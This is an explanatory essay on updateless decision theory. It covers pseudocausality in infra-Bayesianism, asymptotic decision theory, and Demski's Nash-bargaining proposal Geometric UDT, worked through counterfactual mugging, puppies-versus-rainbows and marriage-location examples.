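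*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts introducing the framework, includes a theorem that makes this precise for problems the agent faces repeatedly. If the problem is pseudocausal, then as the agent becomes more patient, the best result in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the best result any policy can achieve in the real problem. Policies that are nearly optimal in the model are then nearly optimal in reality too. So a learner that has counterfactual mugging among its hypotheses, and that does nearly as well in the long run as if it had known the right hypothesis from the start, must eventually pay. Kosoy and Appel also prove that if any method can learn a collection of hypotheses in this sense, choosing the best policy under a prior over the collection will learn it too.

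The theorem applies when each round has its own coin toss and Omega predicts only what the agent would do in that round, so no entanglement lasts beyond the round. It doesn't cover a single toss that applies to every round. Kosoy and Appel's general framework has a similar limit. It allows an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will leave box A behind in the next 100 rounds. It excludes an Omega that requires the agent to leave box A behind for ever, because a change of policy in the remote future would then have a large effect now.

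A critic objected that the high score for contradictions is put in by hand, so the framework only returns the answer its designers wanted. The objection is reasonable for a single round. Kosoy replied that the point is learning. Standard learning agents can fail to reach the best result in repeated problems of this type, while an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it if the problem is pseudocausal. She added that this is a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm itself.

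Kosoy has leaned towards thinking that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed where pseudocausality fails. In her view, an agent that sees something impossible under its hypothesis should discard the hypothesis, and it would be "too updateless" if it kept following a policy based on it. She was prepared to give up reflective consistency in those cases so that agents could learn. She later noted that an agent using a related framework of hers would leave box A behind in repeated transparent Newcomb after all, though the framework departs from UDT in more complicated problems.

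Pseudocausality divides the standard problems differently from Demski's distinction between all-upside and mixed-upside cases:

| | Pseudocausal | Not pseudocausal |
|---|---|---|
| All-upside | XOR blackmail, compared with evidential decision theory | Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor |
| Mixed-upside | Counterfactual mugging | Counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks only those it expects to pay |

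The case at the bottom right is a small variation on Nesov's bet. In this version, Omega never asks a payer it has misjudged to pay, so the payer can't prove Omega wrong. If the predictor in Transparent Newcomb sometimes errs, the problem becomes pseudocausal. It also becomes mixed-upside if the errors count as a separate state.

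## How could the possible selves reach a compromise?

Policy selection adds up the payoffs of all the possible selves, so it sacrifices one of them whenever the others gain enough. An agent could instead adopt only policies that leave no possible self worse off than the updateful baseline, but it would then give up the gains in every mixed-upside case, even when the odds are excellent. The separate methods that Demski suggested in *Two Types of Updatelessness* would be a compromise between these two approaches. One method would handle all-upside cases perfectly, and the other would offer a weaker guarantee in mixed-upside cases.

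*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two similar problems for agents that base their decisions on a logical inductor. In each, the agent can take a prize of 5 or 10. In one, a predictor adds a large reward if it expects the agent to take the 5. The agent learns from experience that the 10 is always worth more, so it settles on the 10 and misses the reward. In the other, the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, but the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets the reward only if the predictor thinks it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. An agent that sees 0 would have to take the 5 instead of the 10 to benefit a self that sees 1, much as in counterfactual mugging.

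### A method for all-upside cases only

An agent using asymptotic decision theory, which dates from late 2016, gets the reward for being predicted but doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. The theory uses *embedders*, which are functions that take a strategy and return the payoff it would earn. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the right embedder puts the strategy into both the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast. It returns $1,000 for "always take both boxes" and $1,000,000 for "always take only box B". The agent copies the better strategy, even if it has already calculated what is in the box.

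The agent also has to learn which embedder describes its situation. It keeps a finite list of candidates and tests each one by plugging itself in as the strategy and checking whether the result matches the payoff it actually gets. Among the candidates that pass, the agent uses the one with the highest predicted payoff. If that prediction is wrong, the agent will usually find out by acting on it.

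This explains why the method refuses to pay Omega. Suppose one embedder returns $4,950 for paying, the average over heads and tails. It passes while the agent refuses, since an agent that refuses gets nothing after either result. But when the agent tries paying after tails, the agent loses $100 and the embedder fails.

In *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, Demski argued that the method fails in the game of Chicken when it plays against a copy of itself. In one embedder, the other driver can see whatever strategy the agent is trying out and responds to it, so the other driver swerves if the agent always goes straight. When the agent puts itself into this embedder, the result is two copies playing each other, which is the real situation, so the embedder passes. Each copy then behaves as if it moved first, and they crash.

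Other researchers disputed this argument. It depends on an embedder that treats the agent differently from a simple program that always goes straight, even when both make the same moves. If embedders must treat them alike, a few crashes are enough to show that the promise is false.

But the method does badly in Chicken even without that embedder. In one version of the game, going straight is worth 1 if the other driver swerves and 0 if both crash, while swerving is worth 0.8. Two copies of the agent do best if each swerves 90% of the time, for an average of 0.81. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) describes how the agent instead moves between two embedders that both pass. One models the other driver as doing whatever the agent does, and the second models the other driver's behaviour as fixed. About 10% of the time, both copies use the second embedder, go straight and crash, which lowers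 the average to about 0.73.

The same post repairs the method with an extra test. The payoff an embedder gives for an action must also match what the agent expects to get if it takes that action itself. The agent's average shortfall against the best strategy then shrinks to zero, provided that the true embedder is on the list and passes both tests, and that some technical conditions hold.

The proof also needs the list to be finite. In an infinite list, the nth embedder could predict that a button gives n electric shocks and then pays out for ever. However many shocks the agent has had, some embedder still predicts that the next press will pay out, so an agent that always trusts the most optimistic embedder will keep pressing.

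So even the easier half of Demski's plan has only a partial solution. He later said he didn't know how to make it fit well with logical induction.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

A different approach uses one rule for both kinds of case by treating the branches of possibility as parties to a bargain. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who posts as Diffractor. It leaves the details open, but *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) gives a definite proposal.

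The proposal uses the *Nash bargaining solution*. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets without an agreement. Among the outcomes that leave no party below its disagreement point, the solution is the one with the highest product of the parties' gains over those points. If two people can divide $100 but get nothing without an agreement, an even split gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a split of 90 and 10 gives only 900. If one of them would get $40 without an agreement, the solution gives that person $70 and the other $30, so each gains $30.

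The choice of units doesn't matter, because counting one person's money in cents instead of dollars multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the order of the products the same. This is useful when the parties are hypotheses about what is valuable, since they may have no common scale.

In Geometric UDT, the agent divides its prior into hypotheses h₁, h₂ and so on. Let Vᵢ(p) be the expected utility of policy p if hypothesis hᵢ is true, and let b be the policy an updateful agent would follow. The agent chooses the policy p that maximises

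[V₁(p) − V₁(b)] × [V₂(p) − V₂(b)] × …

subject to the condition that no bracket is negative. No negotiation takes place. The agent does the whole calculation by itself, before it observes anything, and then carries out the policy as usual.

The condition is necessary because the product of two losses is positive. A policy that loses 3 under one hypothesis and 4 under another scores 12, while a policy that gains 1 and 2 scores only 2. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* noticed that Demski's formula allowed this. The condition excludes it and fits Demski's stated aim of guaranteeing each hypothesis at least what the updateful policy would give it.

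Demski suggests two ways to choose b. The agent could use updateful evidential decision theory or *Thompson sampling*, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its updated probability and acting as if it were true. Either way, a hypothesis influences the disagreement point more as evidence for it grows. He says he chose Nash's solution mostly out of habit and that other bargaining solutions might work.

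### Puppies, rainbows and trade

Demski's motivating example is the machine whose builders don't know whether people value puppies or rainbows. When both hypotheses are nosy neighbours, policy selection makes rainbows whatever the machine learns. Listing the payoffs under each hypothesis shows where this result comes from:

| Policy | If rainbows matter | If puppies matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
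| Make what the evidence favours | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make the opposite | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Values like these have the same effect as cross-branch dependence. Demski notes that the machine's beliefs could produce this effect too. For example, it might believe that in the puppy world Omega simulates the rainbow world, and creates or destroys puppies depending on what the machine does in the simulation.

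An updateful machine makes what the evidence favours, so the disagreement point is 100 if rainbows matter and 90 if puppies do. Always making rainbows adds 100 if rainbows matter but loses 90 if puppies do, so the bargaining rule excludes it. The rule also excludes always making puppies, because that loses 100 if rainbows matter. Mixtures fail too, since each additional 1% of a world given to rainbows adds 1 if rainbows matter but loses 0.9 if puppies do. The rule therefore leaves both payoffs unchanged.

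The hypotheses have nothing to gain here from the trade Demski says they might make, of some rainbows for some puppies. Rainbows take the same resources to make in both worlds, and so do puppies. The rule also ranks the sensible policy equally with making the opposite of what the evidence favours, because the two have the same payoffs. The machine would need some other reason to break the tie, such as each hypothesis giving slightly more weight to its own world.

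Trade becomes possible if the worlds differ in how efficiently they produce each good. Suppose the rainbow world can produce 1 unit of rainbows or 2 units of puppies, while the puppy world can produce 1 unit of puppies or 2 units of rainbows. Under each hypothesis, a unit of the favored good still has the same value in both worlds.

| Policy | If rainbows matter | If puppies matter |
|---|---|---|
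| Make what the evidence favours | 1 | 1 |
| Make the opposite | 2 | 2 |
| Always make rainbows | 3 | 0 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 3 |

Making the opposite now doubles both payoffs, and no mixture gives a higher product of gains. With equal probabilities, policy selection gives the same result, because this policy yields 2, while making only one of the goods yields an average of 1.5.

The two methods can choose different policies if the prior favours one side. If the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of 80%, always making rainbows averages 2.4 and the swap averages 2, so policy selection chooses to make only rainbows, which is worth nothing if the puppy hypothesis is true. The bargaining rule still chooses the swap.

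Demski also offers a version in which the agent raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability before multiplying. With a prior of 80% for rainbows, the agent makes only rainbows in the puppy world, and uses 20% of the rainbow world for rainbows and the rest for puppies. The payoffs are 2.2 if rainbows matter and 1.6 if puppies do. The more likely hypothesis has the higher payoff, but the other's payoff is still above its guaranteed 1.

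The weighted version doesn't favour improbable hypotheses when gains are smaller than 1. A commenter worried that it would, because raising a number below 1 to a small power brings it closer to 1. For example, 0.5 to the power of 0.1 is about 0.93. But multiplying all the gains under one hypothesis by 1,000 multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the agent ranks the policies as before.

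### How the prior is divided

Suppose that heads and tails are separate hypotheses in a single counterfactual mugging. An updateful agent refuses to pay, so both hypotheses have a disagreement point of zero. Paying gains $10,000 under heads but loses $100 under tails, which puts tails below its disagreement point. The rule therefore excludes paying, and an agent following the rule also refuses.

Demski reached the same conclusion in 2024. The self who saw heads would profit from an agreement but has nothing to offer the self who saw tails. He imagined that the self who saw tails might accept some muggings as part of a larger bargain. The simplest such bargain is a pair of opposite muggings on one coin, in which each self gains $9,900.

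Suppose instead that "Omega is honest and the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, paying is worth $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. The only change is how the agent divides the same prior into hypotheses.

| Hypotheses | Gain from paying under each | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Heads; tails | $10,000; −$100 | Refuse |
| Fair coin | $4,950 | Pay |
| Heads has a 5% chance; heads has a 0.5% chance | $405; −$49.50 | Refuse |
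| Fair coin and honest Omega; fraud who asks everyone for $100 | $4,950; −$100 | Refuse |

The third row uses the probabilities that Anna and Ben gave the losing candidate. An agent that thinks they are equally likely to be right gives heads a 2.75% chance. Under policy selection the agent pays, because paying has an expected value of $177.75. Under the bargaining rule it refuses, because paying has a negative expected value if Ben is right.

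The last row is more troubling, because an agent following the rule would refuse to pay even if the chance that Omega is a fraud were one in a million. Under policy selection, the agent would pay until that chance reached about 98%. Weighting the gains by probability doesn't help, because the rule requires that no hypothesis lose, whatever the weights are.

The rule is therefore closely connected to Demski's two kinds of case, mixed-upside and all-upside. The agent averages over uncertainty within a hypothesis, so it accepts mixed-upside exchanges within one. Across hypotheses, it accepts a policy only if no hypothesis loses. If every state is a hypothesis, the permitted policies are the all-upside ones and any that leave every payoff unchanged. An agent that divides its prior this finely refuses even ten muggings with separate coins, because it would lose $1,000 if all ten landed tails.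 It also takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb if "the predictor is wrong" is a separate hypothesis.

Demski gives some indication of where to draw the lines. He presents the proposal in terms of uncertainty about values but believes it can also cover uncertainty about which prior is correct, in which case the hypotheses would be candidate priors. If a coin is fair under every candidate, the uncertainty about it would fall within each prior, so the agent would pay Omega. In 2024 he had asked whether an agent should average over the uncertainty it should be updateless about, and whether it should use products for the rest.

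This seems to be the best reading of the proposal, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. An agent still has to decide whether a doubt about Omega's honesty is a doubt about the world or about which prior to use. The weighted version reduces the problem in one respect. Suppose two hypotheses are dividing 100 units and the agent splits one into two identical copies. The unweighted product counts that side's gain twice, so its share rises from 50 to about 67. In the weighted version, the copies share the original probability and each side still gets 50. But heads and tails are not identical copies of "the coin is fair", and even with weighting, the agent's answer depends on whether it separates them.

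The rule also gives a strange result in Lizard World, where lizards reward visitors who act updatefully everywhere else. Demski says that Geometric UDT addresses the problems he raised in his earlier essay, and it would protect people on Earth if the lizards demanded new behaviour that made those people worse off. But these lizards reward the updateful policy, which is the disagreement point. If Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, any policy of paying Omega loses the lizards' reward, so the agent refuses to pay even if the reward is only $1. With equal weights on the two worlds, an agent using policy selection would refuse only if the reward exceeded $4,950.

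### A fair prior and an honest one

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. According to a standard theorem, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility under some set of weights on the hypotheses, as long as the agent can randomise between policies.

With two hypotheses, one can prove this with a graph. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs under the two hypotheses. Randomising between two policies gives the points on the line between them, so the available points form a convex region. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, this region doesn't overlap with the area above and to the right of its point, where both payoffs would be higher. A straight line through the point can therefore separate the two areas, and its slope gives the weights. With more hypotheses, a plane or its higher-dimensional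 equivalent replaces the line.

Conversely, a policy that maximises expected utility may not be Pareto-optimal if one of the weights is zero. Suppose Omega asks only for a polite word after tails, which costs nothing. An agent that gives heads no weight can refuse and still maximise its expected utility, but refusing isn't Pareto-optimal, because a policy of saying the word would gain $10,000 under heads.

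These are the weights that would justify the bargains above:

| Problem | Prior probability | Weights that justify the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Mugging, with heads and tails separate | Heads 50% | Heads at most 1/101, or about 0.99% |
| Puppies and rainbows | Rainbows 50% | Rainbows 9/19, or about 47.4% |
| The version with trade | Rainbows 50% | Rainbows between 1/3 and 2/3 |

Demski calls the agent's actual beliefs its *honest* prior and the weights implied by the bargain its *fair* prior. An agent using Geometric UDT acts like an ordinary updateless agent with the fair prior. It isn't acting optimally by its honest prior, so in the puppy example it accepts an average of 95 when it could have had 100.

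In that example, the fair prior does little to explain the choice, because with weights of exactly 9/19 and 10/19, all four policies score about 94.7. If the weight on rainbows were any higher, the machine would make only rainbows, and if it were any lower, only puppies. So the agent has to bargain first and then work out the weights from the result, rather than calculate the fair prior and maximise.

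The mugging shows how far apart the two priors can be. An agent that refuses to pay is acting as though heads had less than a 1% chance, although it knows the coin was fair. This is easier to accept if the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world. In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski says that probabilities in updateless theories feel more like a measure of caring.

Harsanyi proved a related theorem for people who share a prior, in which each person's utility has a fixed weight. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights do not work if the people begin with different priors. A Pareto-optimal agent must then judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and its priorities shift over time towards the people whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

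Suppose an agent acts for two people who start with equal weight, and Clara gives rain an 80% chance while David gives it 20%. If it rains, the agent should count Clara's interests four times as much as David's from then on. Both would have agreed to this in advance, because each expected to be right. The agent appears to have learned to trust Clara, but it is only carrying out the original agreement. Similarly, an agent bargaining between candidate priors can follow a fixed policy and still give more control to the candidates that predict well, at least where no payoff depends on what the agent would have done if it had not rained.

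### Is making only rainbows a mistake?

Slepnev, whose discussion with Demski inspired the proposal, thought that always making rainbows was right in the puppy problem. If, under either hypothesis, it doesn't matter which world the rainbows or puppies are made in, then finding out which world is real has no value, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. He suspected that this answer seems wrong because people don't really have half a belief in rainbows and half in puppies. They want the machine to follow a good process for finding out what they value, and a correctly built machine would do that.

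Demski replied that "50% rainbows, 50% puppies" can mean two things. If it is the best description of what people want, the machine should make rainbows. But it may instead describe their uncertainty about whether they truly value only rainbows or only puppies. In that case, he argued, they should want the machine to satisfy their true values, whichever those are, and they know that Geometric UDT does this better.

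The bargain is certain to do at least as well as an updateful machine, but it isn't certain to do better than policy selection. If people's true values are nosy and favour rainbows, always making rainbows gives them 200 and the bargain gives them 100. Compared with always making rainbows, the bargain gives up 100 in one case to avoid losing 90 in the other, and someone who trusts the 50% figure will think this a bad trade.

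Slepnev similarly asked whether the distinction between the two meanings wouldn't disappear if people are uncertain about their values but sure that those values are nosy. Demski came to accept that tying the machine's values to people's values is beneficial only if people's values are not nosy. He still called always making rainbows an avoidable catastrophe if people turn out to love puppies.

Demski and Slepnev still disagree about whether to maximise an average or look for a guarantee. Demski compares his approach to frequentist statistics, which looks for methods that work whatever the true value of a quantity is. He also mentions that infra-Bayesian reasoning, which judges policies by their worst case, might support him. In their worst cases, always making rainbows is worth nothing and the bargain is worth 90. But this doesn't give Slepnev a reason to change his mind, because he was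 asking what maximises expected utility.

Another commenter proposed a simpler repair. The builders should have told the machine to make its own output match the pattern it observes, rather than to maximise the correct pattern everywhere. Each hypothesis then counts only what happens in its own world, and policy selection learns without any bargaining, for an average of 95. This would work if the builders were sure that people don't care about other worlds. Demski had rejected the similar solution of giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, because human values may well be nosy.

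### When nothing can improve on the disagreement point

Demski points out a serious weakness. Suppose one hypothesis assigns every outcome the negative of the utility that another assigns it. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so the only permitted policies leave both where they were. Because their gains are zero, the product of all the gains is also zero, however much a third hypothesis could gain. A policy that gives the third hypothesis 10 and doesn't affect the opposed pair scores 10 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as the disagreement point. When a commenter asked whether one conflicting pair is really enough to cause this, Demski checked the reasoning and agreed that it is.

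The product also fails in a standard problem where no two possible selves have opposed interests. In XOR blackmail, suppose that the baseline is what the agent would get by following evidential decision theory, and that termites and no termites are separate hypotheses. Refusing to pay gains $1,000 over the baseline if the house is sound and nothing if it has termites. The product is zero for every policy, so the rule is indifferent between refusing and paying, even though refusing is better under one hypothesis and no worse under the other.

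One possible fix is to leave a hypothesis out of the product if no permitted policy can improve its payoff, while still requiring that it doesn't lose. The homeowner then maximises the gain for a sound house and refuses. In the example with the opposed pair, the third hypothesis gets its 10. But this doesn't help if the pair is not quite perfectly opposed. Both may then be able to gain a tiny amount, and because the product ignores units, a tiny gain can count as much as a large one.

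It also doesn't help with a very broad set of hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, any change in payoffs hurts at least one of them, so the agent can only follow the disagreement point. Demski expects this to happen often if machine learning produces the hypotheses. He suggests that the policy might need to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition", chosen so that it almost certainly includes human values. Hypotheses outside the coalition would lose their guarantee, and someone would have to decide which to leave out.

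Other bargaining solutions don't let one party block the rest. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* defends a rule that rescales each party's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then maximises their sum. If the scale for each party covers all the available policies, an improbable loser can no longer exclude a policy on its own. But if heads and tails are separate parties in Nesov's bet, paying gives heads a utility of 1 and tails 0, while refusing gives tails 1 and heads 0. The totals are equal whether Omega asks for $1 or $9,000, because rescaling removes the difference in stakes that made the bet attractive.

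### Paying some of the time

In 2024, Demski gave an example of how bargaining might make an agent stop paying after a while. Omega will visit five times, using the same coin toss each time, and the agent starts with $500. If the agent pays k times, it ends with $500 + $10,000k after heads and $500 − $100k after tails. The agent chooses k to maximise the product of these two amounts.

| Payments | Money after heads | Money after tails | Product | Average |
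|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

An agent that values every dollar equally pays five times, but the product is highest at two payments. Each further $100 is a larger share of what the self who saw tails has left. This result fits the feeling that paying Omega once may be reasonable but paying for ever is foolish.

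Demski's calculation depends on a disagreement point of $0, meaning that heads and tails both end up with nothing if they fail to agree. Under Geometric UDT, the rule he later proposed, the disagreement point is the updateful policy, which leaves each of them with $500. The first payment then makes the tails self worse off, so the agent never pays. The example therefore supports his general idea that a bargain can depend on the size of the stakes, but Geometric UDT doesn't reproduce the example's result.

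A more ordinary explanation for the same behaviour is that the agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth. With a fair coin, such an agent maximises the average of the logarithms of the two amounts, which is the same as maximising their product. It would therefore pay twice without any bargaining.

Garrabrant's *geometric rationality*, which gave Geometric UDT its name, uses products much more widely. He replaces the ordinary average of several utilities with a geometric one, in which the agent raises each utility to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In one of his examples, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Then Bob hears that he has an 80% chance of a job he would love in California. They decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't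 get it.

Suppose that their utilities are as follows:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob | 2 | 8 | 40 |

Without the job, Boston has a product of 32 and Atlanta a product of 10. With an 80% chance of California, a plan to fall back on Boston gives Alice 4 and Bob 33.6 on average, for a product of 134.4. A plan to fall back on Atlanta gives them 4.2 and 32.4, for a product of about 136.1. Bob does so well in California that it is fairer to favour Alice in the other outcome.

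If the job falls through, an updateful couple would recalculate and choose Boston. Garrabrant's couple sticks with Atlanta, because the chance of California was already Bob's share of the benefit. Being updateless also protects them from exploitation, because someone could charge them a fee for switching plans if they changed their minds whenever a possibility disappeared.

The couple violates the *independence axiom* of standard expected utility theory, which requires that a preference between two options not reverse when the same chance of California is added to both. Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the axiom. Demski calls the connection with his own proposal "a bit weak", because Geometric UDT always chooses a policy that maximises ordinary expected utility under some prior.

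That is true of any one problem, but different problems can require different priors. A weighted sum favours Atlanta as the fallback only if Alice's utility counts more than six times as much as Bob's, and with those weights the couple would also choose Atlanta if there were no job. An agent that worked out a fair prior separately for each problem could therefore reverse its preferences as Garrabrant's couple does. To avoid this, it would have to bargain once, over a single policy for every situation it might face.
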